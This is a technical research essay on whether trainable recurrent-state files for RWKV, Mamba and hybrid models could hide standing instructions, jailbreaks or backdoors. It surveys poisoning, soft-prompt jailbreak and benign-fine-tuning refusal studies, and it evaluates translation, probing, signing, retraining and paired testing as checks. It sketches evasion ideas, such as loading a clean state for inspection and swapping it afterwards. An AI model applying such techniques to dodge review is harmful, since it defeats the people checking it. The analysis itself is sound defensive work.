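The training times leave out the work of collecting and testing the example solutions. Young also trained the adapter for 50 steps and the state for only 20, so the table does not show that states are faster to train in general. RWKV's *Fine-tuning* lists 8.2 GB of memory for training a state for the 2.9-billion-parameter RWKV-7 and 8.8 GB for LoRA, so hardware that can train one can usually train the other.

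In most rows of the table, a state file closely resembles an adapter. An organisation that already reviews adapters before staff can use them could apply the same rule to state files, as long as its inventory of model files includes state files.

The main practical difference between state files and adapters is that states are easier to switch. In Ai00's web interface, a user can change the state in the middle of a session but has to restart the server to remove an adapter. Young likewise presents switching tasks without reloading the model as an advantage of state files. A record made when the server starts may be enough to identify which adapters affected a reply, but to identify the state, the server would have to record which one was active for each reply.

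## Whether a state file could hide an instruction, a backdoor or a jailbreak

No one appears to have published a test of an initial state trained to misbehave. The closest thing in the state-tuning literature is a warning from Kang and colleagues that adversaries could use their method to "efficiently fine-tune pretrained SSMs on harmful or biased data", where SSMs are state-space models. They suggest monitoring and limits on fine-tuning. Their warning is about efficiency, not concealment, and would apply to any efficient way of adapting a model.

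For now, any answer has to rest on how recurrent states work and on experiments with soft prompts, adapters and KV caches. The answer also depends on what the state has to do. A standing instruction must last for a whole conversation, a jailbreak may only need to change the first few words of a response, and a backdoor must have no effect until its trigger appears.

An attacker can also disrupt a recurrent state during use with text, which a reviewer can at least read. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) found that short phrases made Mamba and the hybrid Jamba-1.7-Mini lose information from earlier in the prompt.

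### A standing instruction

A state can carry some instructions. RWKV's file that biases replies towards classical Chinese acts as an instruction that wouldn't appear in a prompt log. It isn't secret, but only because RWKV describes it honestly. Qwen3.5-4B could also usually follow an instruction about language from its recurrent state alone. That state came from readable text, but the same numbers saved in a file would have the same effect without the text.

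It is less clear how long an instruction could last. If the instruction is to reply in French, each French reply makes the next one more likely to be in French. But if it is to recommend a certain company, and the user first asks about products after 5,000 tokens, nothing in the earlier replies would have reinforced it. With a gate of 0.999, only 0.7% of the initial state would remain by then, although a gate of 0.9999 would leave 61%. The state in some Mamba-2 heads fades even more slowly, so fading makes such an instruction harder to hide but doesn't rule it out.

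Whether a state could hide an instruction also depends on the instruction's content. A state that favours a well-known company only has to make a familiar name more likely. To give out an unfamiliar phone number, a state would have to store the exact digits, and Qwen3.5-4B could not look up a single dictionary entry from its state alone.

A visible instruction might also weaken a hidden one that conflicts with it. When Afendulev and colleagues paired the recurrent state from one context with the attention cache from another, the state determined the output language, so the attention layers may not protect the model. But the visible context in that experiment had no influence on the recurrent state. In normal use, a system prompt that asks for English fills the cache and also changes the recurrent state after the state file is loaded. It would therefore counteract a hidden instruction to use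 French more than the cache alone did in the experiment.

Prompt review would miss cases where the output changes but the visible prompt stays the same. Experiments on altered KV caches come closest to this situation. In *Whose Narrative is it Anyway?*, Ganesh, Iyer and Ananthan (2025) overwrote part of the cache in four Qwen3 models (4 to 32 billion parameters) with contents from a harmless, unrelated topic while the models were writing an answer. The answer moved to that topic in 64 of 324 runs.

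In all 64 runs where the topic changed, the overwriting covered every layer. The settings imply that about 108 runs covered every layer, for a success rate of around 59%. The topic never changed when the overwriting covered only a quarter of the layers. This is mildly reassuring for hybrid models, because a state file puts nothing in their attention layers. But three quarters of the layers in Qwen3.5 are recurrent, far more than the quarter that was too few in Qwen3, and Qwen3 has no recurrent layers at all. The result therefore doesn't show whether changing only the recurrent layers of a hybrid would be enough.

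The effect was also erratic, with some answers staying on the new topic and others drifting back to the original. In one run, the model kept to its original topic for about 800 tokens and then switched. A larger overwrite at the same point made it repeat itself until it ran out of space. Gradient descent could probably produce a more reliable change, since it adjusts the numbers until the output is right. The delayed switch is still a reason not to trust a short test of any altered memory.

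In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks via Reused KV Cache of Reasoning*, Zhu, Jung and Szyller (2026) studied systems that save the cache from one answer and reuse it for later questions. Such a cache can keep the influence of text that the system has since deleted. They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the later question was the one the attacker had prepared for, the models produced the attacker's chosen output 40–79% of the time. When the system had to search for a relevant cache, the rate was 16–46%.

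A popular text classifier flagged only 1% of the saved texts. This figure overstates how well the attack was hidden, because the classifier looks for malicious instructions. The texts contained the attacker's chosen answer, so a person who checked the facts might have noticed something wrong. Some of the successes on multiple-choice questions would have happened anyway, because the models sometimes chose the same wrong option without a poisoned cache.

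Zhu and colleagues also made a comparison that is more useful for judging state files. They computed a fresh cache from the saved text alone, without the deleted text before it. For every model and dataset, this fresh cache led to the attacker's output less often than the original cache did. Stored numbers can therefore influence an answer in ways that the accompanying text does not reveal, and a trained state file has no accompanying text to check.

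### A jailbreak

Fading matters less for a jailbreak. A refusal usually starts in the first few words of a reply, and a model that has begun to comply tends to continue, so a state that changed only the opening could change the whole answer. Most of Young's corrected programming answers differed from the failed ones in the opening.

Refusal also seems to depend on something fairly simple inside the model. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) starts from the finding that a single direction in the vectors passing between layers governs refusal in attention-based models, and compares these models with other architectures. A detector of harmful requests trained on an attention-based model also worked on a state-space model after a rotation lined up the two models' vectors. Removing the matching direction made a model answer attacks it would otherwise refuse, while removing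 a random direction of the same size had much less effect.

A recurrent layer adds its output to these same vectors. If the queries just before an answer matched something in the initial state, the layer's output could in principle counteract the refusal direction at that point. The frozen weights would not prevent this, because the model can already both refuse and comply, and the state would only have to shift it toward complying.

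Young found that a trained state had almost no effect on next-token probabilities at the end of the prompt, where the model begins to refuse or comply. This is the best evidence against a state file hiding a jailbreak, since such a small shift would probably not overturn a firm refusal. But Young's training was brief and penalised large state values. RWKV's recipe uses much longer training and a higher learning rate, and an attacker would have no reason to keep the state small.

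The effect of a state file would depend heavily on the length of the prompt. In a head with a gate of 0.99, 74% of the initial state remains after a 30-token request, but almost none remains if a 1,000-token system prompt comes first. In a hybrid model, the attention layers would also keep any safety rules from the system prompt in their cache. A jailbreak that worked on a bare model might therefore fail in a service with long instructions.

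Some older experiments show that freezing a model's weights provides little protection. In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) trained only a few input vectors to overcome refusals in four open models of about 7 billion parameters each, leaving the weights unchanged. The vectors also worked on harmful requests outside the training set, with a success rate close to 100% by a cumulative measure. On Llama 2, training the vectors took less computation than fine-tuning the model to remove its refusals, and worked at least as well.

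The cumulative measure is generous because it counts a request as a success if the model complied at any point during training. In tests on individual requests, repeated attempts raised the success rate for Llama 2 from 68.5% to 100%. A state file contains only one set of numbers, so its rate would probably be lower than the cumulative figure. Schwinn and colleagues also counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success, so nonsense could pass. But their other measurements showed that the answers were fluent and, for most of the models, significantly more toxic than before, so nonsense is unlikely to explain the result.

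In *SOS! Soft Prompt Attack Against Open-Source Large Language Models*, Yang, Backes and colleagues (2024) modified the vector for a single token and left all other weights unchanged. When that token appeared in the input, Vicuna-7B refused only 4 of 100 harmful questions. Vicuna was one of the easier models to jailbreak at the time, so this result is weaker evidence than the results for Llama 2.

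These studies show that a few thousand learned numbers can jailbreak a model without changes to the rest of it. They are weaker evidence that an initial state could do the same, because in both studies the learned vectors came after the request, close to the start of the answer, while an initial state comes before everything else. The models also used only attention, so the vectors did not fade as a recurrent state can. A jailbreak by state file therefore looks plausible for short prompts but quite uncertain for long ones.

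Even if a state file could jailbreak a model, it would add little to what a determined user can already do, because anyone with the weights can remove refusals by fine-tuning. The risk is greater for an operator who loads a state for role-play or coding and does not know that it also weakens refusals. The harm may continue after the operator removes the file. Schwinn and colleagues report that a model compromised through its input vectors can be used to create jailbreaks in ordinary language.

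### A backdoor

A recurrent state seems well suited to storing dormant content, because anything stored under a key that ordinary text never queries would have no effect until a matching query arrived. In Gated DeltaNet, such content would also escape most erasure.

But the gate would still shrink the backdoor's effect on the state. Each French reply reinforces an instruction to write French, whereas a silent backdoor leaves nothing in the replies to reinforce it. A backdoor that worked in the first message might be too weak to work by the twentieth.

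The frozen weights limit a backdoor more than a jailbreak. State tuning cannot teach the model to compute a special query for the trigger, so a backdoor would have to use queries the model already computes. If related words have similar queries, as Qwen3.5-4B's mistakes about word lists suggest, a backdoor meant for one word might also respond to several others, making it easier to discover by accident.

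In a hybrid, the initial state also alters early KV cache entries, which could help the backdoor survive because they would remain at the start of the context, somewhat like a soft prompt. But the state would give much less control over these entries than training them directly, because the frozen weights still compute them from the user's text.

Backdoors work in ordinary soft prompts. The closest match to a state file is *PoisonPrompt* (Yao, Lou and Qin, 2023), which kept the model's weights frozen and used a soft prompt that is always present, whether or not the trigger appears. *BadPrompt* (Cai, Xu and colleagues, 2022) also put backdoors into models with learned prompts, but it trained the model's weights as well, so the backdoor may not have been in the prompt. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) trained adapters on data that included some poisoned examples.

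| Study | Trained part | Models | Backdoor success | Normal performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | Soft prompt and model weights | RoBERTa-large | 89–99% | Little loss |
| Yao and colleagues | Soft prompt | BERT, RoBERTa, LLaMA-7B | 97–100% | Accuracy loss under 10% |
| Yang and colleagues | Vector for one token | Four chat models, 7–13 billion parameters | Up to 99.9% | Unchanged without the trigger |
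| Lelle | LoRA adapter | Qwen2.5 1.5B and 7B, Llama 3.2 1B | Up to 100% | About 95% accuracy on the 1.5B model, as without poisoning |

Three of the four studies gave the attacker an easy task, which makes their high success rates less alarming than they look. Yao and colleagues, Cai and colleagues and Lelle all had the model classify a text, so the backdoor only had to change one label. Yang and colleagues tested longer outputs, and in their best result Vicuna-7B reproduced a chosen sentence exactly in 999 of 1,000 cases. But their learned vector enters the model only when the trigger token appears, so it has no effect on other inputs. A state file is active from the first token and would have to be trained to leave the output unchanged when the trigger is absent.

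The soft prompts in *PoisonPrompt* did have to learn this, and they were small. For LLaMA-7B, 32 input vectors of 4,096 numbers each contain about 131,000 numbers in total, roughly 1% of the size of Qwen3.5-4B's state, so a state probably has enough room for a backdoor. A more important difference than size is that an attention-based model can attend to a soft prompt at full strength throughout the text.

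Lelle's results show that an adapter's capacity can affect whether a backdoor works. With the same number of poisoned examples, adapters of rank 16 and 32 reached 100% success, while rank-8 adapters averaged 53%. Accuracy on normal inputs was about the same for all three. But even the rank-8 adapters had about 9 million trained parameters, many more than the soft prompts that did better. The number of trained parameters is evidently a poor predictor of whether a backdoor will work, perhaps because some kinds of parameters are easier to train than others.

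Someone who trained a state on a dataset from an unknown source could also, in principle, publish a backdoor without knowing it. In Lelle's main experiment, poisoning about 4% of the training examples was enough to create a backdoor. With about 2%, the backdoor almost never worked on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, but the 7-billion-parameter model needed fewer poisoned examples. Lelle tested only adapters, so we don't know if state tuning would learn a pattern that appears in so few examples.

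A small training set, like the one Young used for state tuning, may make a backdoor harder to hide, but not impossible. Cai and colleagues used 32 training examples for most of their tasks and compared their attack with four existing ones. Two of the existing attacks reduced normal accuracy to around 50%, no better than guessing between two labels, which a user would notice quickly. Their own attack did not cause this drop.

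In a purely recurrent model, a state file can reproduce almost everything that a soft prompt does, so if someone made a backdoored soft prompt for an RWKV model, a state file could carry almost the same backdoor. But none of the models in the table is recurrent, and learned prompts have generally worked poorly on recurrent models.

Researchers could test this harmlessly by training a state that makes the model answer in French if the prompt contains a certain word and in English otherwise. They could then check whether the word still triggers French when hundreds or thousands of tokens come before it. They would also need to check how often related words trigger French.

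In work on learned prompts for image models, *Exposing Functional Fusion* (2026) describes an earlier attack that uses an extra learned token to turn a backdoor on or off. A server that can switch between state files could allow something similar, even if no single file contains a backdoor. An operator could load a clean state for an inspection and a different one afterwards, and the prompts would look the same.

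### Weaker refusals without bad intent

Harmless training data can also weaken a model's refusals. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on five ordinary datasets, producing 138 versions (*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*). Compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of them.

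Whether training weakened refusals depended heavily on the type of data. On the seven main models, LoRA training on general instructions or coding weakened refusals in 54 of 63 runs. Training on maths problems or medical questions did so in only 3 of 42 runs, and those 3 all used the same base model. Many of the published RWKV states are for answering questions or for writing, which is closer to the general instruction and coding data than to the maths and medical data.

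To see where the change occurs inside the model, Cao and colleagues also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell harmful from harmless requests using the original model's internal vectors, then applied them to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the probes separated the two kinds of request as well as before, even in models that now complied with most harmful ones, so those models still represented the requests as harmful. At the last token before the answer, the separation fell to a median of 38% of its original size in models with weakened refusals, compared with 87% in the others.

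We might expect this if harmless examples mostly teach a model to begin every answer helpfully. State tuning could teach the same habit, because the openings of the training answers influence the initial state most. The change can also happen quickly. In the runs that ended with weaker refusals, compliance rose 22 points over 200 training steps, and 25 of those steps produced 9 of the points. Young trained for a similar number of steps, 20.

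Young's state may have a smaller effect. Young trained it on solutions the model wrote itself, which may disturb the model's other behaviour less than training on someone else's solutions would. Young's measurement at the end of the prompt also points to a small effect, but it may not apply to harmful requests, whose queries could match other parts of the state.

*Efficiency vs. Alignment* (Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues, 2025) compared several tuning methods on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Across 235 versions tuned on harmless conversations, the average safety score fell by 2.6 points out of 100, which was not statistically significant. But methods that learn prompt vectors tended to lower the score, while the adapter methods LoRA and IA3 tended to raise it.

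LoRA therefore looked fairly safe in this study and harmful in the one by Cao and colleagues. The datasets may explain the difference, since Taraghi and colleagues chose conversations that other researchers had already cleaned and filtered. They also used smaller adapters and, in many runs, a much lower learning rate. The tuning method alone is not enough to predict how refusals will change. State tuning acts more like a learned prompt than an adapter, which is some reason for concern, but neither study included a recurrent model or a trained state.

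The base model's behaviour would also matter. Before any tuning, the Mistral model in Taraghi and colleagues' study gave safe answers to only 55% of harmful prompts, compared with 94% for the Llama model. If a model complies with many harmful requests after loading a state file, we can't attribute this to the file without also testing the same model starting from a state of zeros.

A test of refusals could also miss other kinds of harm. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes studies in which training on narrow data, such as bad medical advice, made models behave badly in unrelated situations. This happened with Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, and even an adapter of rank 1, the lowest possible, could cause it. These models can still refuse direct harmful requests, so researchers distinguish the problem from a jailbreak. The paper itself argues that steering a model's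 activations can also cause the problem, without changing the weights. A state trained on poor advice in one field might therefore leave refusals intact and still make the model less trustworthy in other fields.

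## Whether a trained state can be translated into words

If a reviewer could turn a state file back into a readable prompt, ordinary prompt review would be enough to check it. This is more realistic when a model computed the state by reading text, because there is an original text to look for. A trained state may not match any text.

### Checking a state that came from text

When many requests begin with the same system prompt, a server running a hybrid model can process the prompt once, save the resulting state and start each request from it, as *FrontierReplay* (2026) describes. Anyone who has the text behind a saved state can check the state by running the text through the same model from a state of all zeros and comparing the result with the saved one. If they match, everything in the saved state can be explained by the text.

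Different hardware rounds numbers differently, so the comparison needs some tolerance, but not much. The state that Young trained for Qwen3.5-4B probably contains no number larger than about 0.0014 once scaled, yet it raised the model's programming score by more than 20 points. A loose comparison could miss a change of that size in an otherwise genuine state.

A reviewer without the text would have to recover it from the numbers, which researchers have done for attention-based models. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that two different prompts almost surely give different hidden states, the vectors a model computes at each token. Its recovery method tries every possible first token until one reproduces the observed vector, then does the same for each later token. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2025) reports recovering prompts of up to 4,112 tokens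 from a model's internal vectors.

These methods don't work directly on state files. The token-by-token search needs the vector at every position, while a state file contains only the final state. Even a perfect search would fail on most trained states, because a proof of this kind shows only that at most one text produces a given state, and there may be none. For a trained state, translation has to mean something looser, such as finding words that describe what the state makes the model do.

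### Why the nearest words can mislead

An obvious way to translate a soft prompt is to replace each learned vector with the word whose embedding is closest. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed that the resulting words can be unrelated to what the prompt does. They trained soft prompts for GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) on five classification tasks. The training loss had one term for mistakes on the task and another for distance from the embeddings of an unrelated text. They used 62 such texts: 32 instructions for other tasks and 30 random sentences.

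| Task | Accuracy, ordinary soft prompt | Accuracy, prompt close to unrelated text | Word overlap with that text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two labels | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1% |
| Film reviews, five labels | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2% |
| News topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4% |
| Subjective or objective | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| Type of answer wanted | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1% |

Accuracy fell by only 1.1 points on average. The words nearest to a prompt that sorts film reviews could therefore almost exactly match the instructions for a different task. The effect was stronger in larger models and weaker for very short prompts. Four-token prompts that kept their accuracy had an overlap below 60%.

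Vectors that translate to the same word can be very different inputs to the model. Suppose two words have the embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), and each vector translates to the word with which it has the largest dot product, as in the experiment. The vectors (1, 0.9) and (1, −5) then both translate to the first word, despite their very different second coordinates. Real embeddings have many more dimensions, which leaves much more room for vectors that translate to a word but affect the model differently from it.

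Khashabi and colleagues warn that someone could hide a malicious prompt behind a harmless translation. Ordinary soft prompts also translate to seemingly irrelevant words, so the nearest words are a poor guide even when nobody is hiding anything. The method would not be well defined for a state file, because a state has no separate vector for each word and each layer stores its numbers in its own coordinates.

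### Having the model describe a soft prompt

*Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts* (Ramati, Gottesman and Geva, 2024) uses the model itself to translate a soft prompt into words. The method, InSPEcT, runs a soft prompt through the model and copies the resulting vectors from one layer into a second run. The prompt for the second run lists descriptions of several other tasks and ends with placeholder tokens, which receive the copied vectors. The model then continues the pattern by writing a description of the soft prompt's task.

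Ramati and colleagues tested soft prompts of 7, 14, 28 and 56 tokens on two Llama chat models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. For a prompt trained to sort news articles, one description was "Identify the topic of this article: technology, business, sports, world". The best descriptions named every label and scored 0.8–0.9 out of 1 on ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with reference descriptions. Descriptions were sometimes unclear early in training, but they improved as the soft prompt became more accurate at its task. Longer prompts also gave better descriptions. The researchers left out the answer-type task because both accuracy and descriptions were poor, so their results cover the other four tasks in the table.

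InSPEcT partly solves the problem with using nearest words, because its description depends on how the model processes the vectors and not only on which words they resemble. But these soft prompts were trained normally, with no attempt to disguise them. The examples in the second run also lead the model to expect a classification task. To describe a state that makes a model role-play, or makes it refuse less often, a reviewer would have to guess which other examples to use.

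The method can still reveal something the trainer did not intend. In SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, some words happen to correlate with particular labels. Ramati and colleagues trained ten soft prompts on SNLI and had the model describe the features it used for each label. When some of these words appeared in the descriptions, the model's predictions were also more biased. However, a reviewer of an unknown state file would not know in advance which words to look for, as the researchers did.

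The simplest way to translate a state file into words is to load it and ask the model what its instructions are. Experiments by Afendulev and colleagues suggest that the answers would be unreliable. When hybrid models had only their recurrent state, they followed an instruction about language more reliably than they could name the language. They also mixed up parts of the words they had read. After a list that included "sunflower" and "moonlight", they often accepted "sunlight" as one of the words, but they rarely did so when the list contained only "sun" or only "light" as part of a word.

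### Models trained to describe activations

More recent methods train a model to describe the activations, or internal vectors, of another model. An activation oracle is a copy of the model with a LoRA adapter that lets it answer questions about vectors placed in its prompt. *Activation Oracles* (2025) tests whether oracles can name a secret word that a model has learned to hint at but never state, and whether they can detect that fine-tuning has made a model misaligned. The oracles' training included no vectors from fine-tuned models.

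A natural language autoencoder uses two models. The first describes a vector h in words z, and the second tries to rebuild the vector from those words. In the notation of *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), training minimises the average of

1 − cos(AR(z), h)

where AR(z) is the rebuilt vector. The value is zero when the two vectors point the same way. Nobody has to choose a question, so the description could mention something a reviewer would not have thought to ask about.

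The descriptions also include made-up details. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) tested three Claude models and found that the descriptions made false claims about the text the model had read, at a rate that did not fall with training. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Chen (2026) found that unsupported details increased under the usual training method, even as the descriptions became more useful for predicting behaviour. Chen's alternative training method limited the increase.

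A description can also help to rebuild a vector by copying nearby text, but a trained state has no original text to copy. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a version that received vectors from 12 consecutive tokens produced descriptions that shared 11.2 consecutive tokens with the original text on average, compared with 2.8 for the usual version.

Oracles can also miss things that are there. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that an oracle's answer comes with no indication of confidence, and cites a finding that about half of free-text answers are too generic to check.

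No one appears to have trained an oracle or a natural language autoencoder on recurrent states. Existing ones read the residual stream, the vectors that pass between layers. Even the oracle for Qwen3.6-27B in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), which reads every layer, reads only these vectors. A reviewer could use such an oracle to examine a state indirectly by loading the state file, giving the model a neutral prompt and asking the oracle about the resulting vectors. But these vectors would reflect only the part of the state that the prompt's queries retrieved.

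Work on adapters offers a better template. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) takes many fine-tuned versions of one model, each with a known training topic, and trains a single adapter that lets any of them answer questions such as what topic it was trained on. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) refines this approach by giving the adapter the base model's output and the change from fine-tuning as separate inputs.

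Researchers could do the same with state files. Young's states took three minutes each to train, so training 500 states with known purposes would take about 25 hours on one graphics card. Researchers could then train an adapter to describe the purpose of whichever state the model starts from. The important test would be on states whose purposes are unlike those in the training set, or states with a second purpose that the trainer had tried to hide.

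### Reading a state as a list of words

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, developed a way to read recurrent states directly, which they call a Jacobian lens. For each layer, they estimate how a small change to each number in the state would alter the model's final vectors, averaged over 1,000 Wikipedia passages. These averages form a matrix J. Multiplying J by the state, written as one long list of numbers s, gives a vector Js that the model's output step can turn into a ranking of words.

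The lens can find ideas that the text never mentions. When Mamba-2 processed a question about the US state where the Space Needle stands, the lens ranked "Seattle" first in one layer's state from the word "Needle" to the end of the question. On six sets of tasks, the lens recovered such intermediate ideas more often from Mamba-2's state than from its residual stream.

The lens recovers much less of a long list. Towards the end of an 80-word list, an average of 6.7 earlier words ranked in the top five in at least one layer of Mamba-2, compared with 3.1 in a Nemotron hybrid. The other words may have faded from the state, or the lens may have missed them.

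Wang and Reid applied the lens to states produced by text. A trained initial state would be harder to read because the averages leave out the first 16 tokens of each passage, while an initial state acts before the first token. The lens also gives single words, so it might show "French" but could not show that the model should use French only after a certain trigger.

Another limit is that J would discard most of the detail in the state. For one layer of Qwen3.5-4B, it would turn 524,288 numbers into 2,560, so at least 521,728 independent directions of change to the state (99.5%) would have no effect on the reading. Many of these probably have little effect on the model's answers either, but some could matter for unusual prompts, because J is an average over ordinary text.

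Wang and Reid also inserted a single concept into the state and tested whether the model could name it. Nemotron named 93 of 99 concepts, Mamba-3 named 49 of 101, Mamba-2 named 4 of 99 and Mamba-1 named none. These results show that some models can put part of their state into words, but the test made this easy. The researchers had written the start of an affirmative answer, so the model only had to supply the word. They had also used the lens to choose a direction associated with that word.

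### A dictionary of state writes

In *WriteSAE*, Young trains a sparse autoencoder to approximate each state as a sum of a few recurring components, called atoms, from a learned dictionary. Each atom has the form vwᵀ, like the update that Gated DeltaNet writes at each token. Researchers usually train such dictionaries on the residual stream, as Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) did with a small Mamba model in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*. Young instead used states that Qwen3.5-0.8B produced while processing 5,000 web texts.

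Researchers label an atom by looking at the text where it is active. One of Young's atoms was active at punctuation next to list numbers, and another at parts of newly introduced names. In principle, a reviewer could break a trained state into atoms and look up their labels.

To test the atoms, Young removed the model's own write at one token and inserted the most active atom in its place. At 92.4% of 4,851 positions, this kept the model's next-token probabilities closer to the original than deleting the write did. However, deletion is a weak baseline. The atom reduced the median KL divergence from 1.09 to 0.40 in one of the three layers tested, but only from 2.82 to 2.07 and from 2.58 to 1.82 in the other two.

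When Young retrained the dictionary with different random seeds, fewer than 1% of the atoms had a close match in another run. The runs produced similar numbers of each broad type of atom, so the method finds a consistent kind of structure. But two reviewers who trained their own dictionaries would break the same state into almost entirely different parts.

The method also failed on Qwen3.5-4B, a larger model. Atoms did better than deletion at 48% of positions, about what chance would give, even though this model's dictionary rebuilt states more accurately than the smaller model's did. A dictionary can therefore reproduce a state's numbers well without finding parts that work in the model. On RWKV-7 1.5B the rate was 45.3%, which is discouraging because the published state files described earlier are for RWKV models.

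A component's label can also be a poor guide to its effect. When Young strengthened components that were most active at sentence boundaries, the 4-billion-parameter model wrote a third fewer line breaks, although someone who knew only the label might have expected more.

Such a dictionary may not cover a trained state, since Young trained it only on states produced by text. Young's comparison of designs also used only 32 atoms per state, and a sum of 32 atoms contains at most 32 independent patterns (a rank of 32). A trained 128 × 128 matrix can contain 128, so the atoms could leave 96 of them unexplained.

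### What a probe can and cannot tell

A probe, the kind of simple classifier that Cao and colleagues used to detect harmful requests, can detect only what it was trained to detect. In the S₀ tuning experiments, Young trained a probe on the recurrent state at the last token of the prompt to predict whether the model would solve a programming problem. It reached an AUC of 0.93, compared with 0.90 for a probe on the residual stream. The AUC is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen solved problem higher than a randomly chosen failed one, so guessing would give 0.5.

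The state therefore contains information about whether the model will succeed, but the probe may only have learned to recognise easy problems. The probe also read the state after the model had processed a prompt, not the trained initial state. Training a probe to read state files would require many files with known contents.

Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, show that probes can recover private information from a recurrent state when such examples exist. They had Qwen3.5-2B read invented personal histories and gave their probes only 0.17% of the numbers in its recurrent state. In 84–89% of cases, the probes correctly identified which of four private conditions the person had, compared with 25% for guessing. After 24 turns of unrelated conversation, the rate was still 42%, compared with 21% for matched histories without the original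 condition.

Instructions were harder to read. In one experiment, the probes identified two rules for the model's replies only 37% and 35% of the time, while the model followed those rules in at least 96% of cases. The comparison is uneven because the model had its whole state and its attention cache, but it shows that a model can reliably follow an instruction that probes usually fail to identify.

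### What a translation could establish

A translation is most useful when it reveals something unexpected. If a company's name ranks highly in the translation of a state that its publisher describes as a role-play aid, a reviewer can load the state and ask the model for recommendations to see whether it favors that company. This check takes little time, even if the translation turns out to be wrong.

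A harmless translation is much weaker evidence. A hundred-word description contains roughly a thousand bits. If Qwen3.5-4B's state could store information as densely as the tiny RWKV-7 model's state did in the earlier recall test, it could hold nearly seven million bits. Most trained states probably use far less, but none of these methods can show that a description is complete. A correct description of a role-play state could still omit a backdoor, especially one stored under a key that the model does not query while producing the description.

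A reviewer could check a translation by running it through the model from an all-zero initial state and comparing the resulting state with the trained state in the file. A close match would confirm the translation, but an accurate translation might not produce one, because two different states can have the same effect.

If a written prompt produces the behaviour publishers want, they could avoid the problem by publishing the prompt together with the state computed from it. Anyone with the same model can then check that the two match.

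## Checking a state file without translating it

A user who can't read a state file can still find out where it came from, compare the model's answers with and without it, measure the values it contains, and monitor the model while it runs. Checking the file's origin takes the least effort.

### Where the file came from

A digital signature is a short code that a publisher computes from a file with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the publisher signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. A signature would therefore reveal that someone had swapped the state on a server or altered it while converting it for another program. But neither a signature nor a safe format such as safetensors would reveal that the publisher had trained the state to misbehave or unknowingly used poisoned data.

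General security guidance covers this kind of check. Le Mercier, Demeester and Develder (2026) note in *CLASP* that OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of software risks, ranks prompt injection (instructions planted in a model's input) as the top risk for language-model applications. The 2025 edition of the list also has a supply-chain entry that covers malicious LoRA adapters and recommends signatures and checksums. NIST, the US standards institute, published a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning in 2025 that includes poisoned data and poisoned models from third parties. Neither document covers recurrent states, but the same advice suits a state file.

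### Training the state again

If the publisher also releases the training data and settings, someone else can repeat the training. With Young's recipe, this takes about 48 solutions and three minutes on one graphics card.

The new numbers will probably not match the published ones. State tuning starts both runs from zeros, but rounding differs from run to run and the examples may come in a different order. The Adam optimiser can magnify tiny differences because it moves each number by about the learning rate even if the gradient is very small. Suppose rounding makes one gradient 0.000001 in the first run and −0.000001 in the second. With a learning rate of 0.001, the two versions of that number are 0.002 apart after one step, which is a tenth of the distance a number can move in Young's whole run.

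The user therefore has to compare behaviour, which also varies between honest runs. The gains from Young's ten main runs on Qwen3.5-4B had a standard deviation of 1.7 percentage points, and the gains from a second ten runs with the same method had a standard deviation of 4.0. The difference between two runs varies √2 times as much as a single run, so a gap of 5 to 11 points, or four to nine of Young's 84 test problems, would not be suspicious.

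A match shows that the stated data can produce the behaviour the user tested, but the published file could still contain something else, because very different files can get similar scores. For example, Young's state for only the first eight recurrent layers did as well as the one for all 24, and Lelle's backdoored adapters did as well as clean adapters on normal inputs.

A user who has successfully retrained a state can keep the new one and discard the published file, along with anything hidden in it. Any poison in the training data would carry over to the new state, but 48 short programs are few enough to read. Reading the data is less practical for a state trained on thousands of conversations, and a few poisoned examples would be easy to miss.

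### Comparing answers with and without the state

In a paired test, the user runs the same prompts from the loaded state and from an all-zero state, with random sampling switched off. The user should first confirm that the loaded state has any effect, since some software ignores it without warning. Running the all-zero state twice shows how much the answers vary even when the state is the same.

The prompts should cover much more than the state's stated purpose. For a role-play state, they should include harmful requests that the model normally refuses, harmless requests that it normally answers, and unrelated tasks such as arithmetic. Some of the prompts should come late in long conversations.

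Because both runs use the same prompts, the user can focus on the answers that changed. Suppose the model refuses 190 of 200 harmful requests when it starts from zeros and 176 when it starts from the loaded state, with 16 answers changing from refusal to compliance and 2 changing the other way. If the state made neither kind of change more likely, the 18 changes would split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 16 to 2 would happen in only about one in 760 such tests. A few hundred prompts are therefore enough to detect a moderate drop in refusals.

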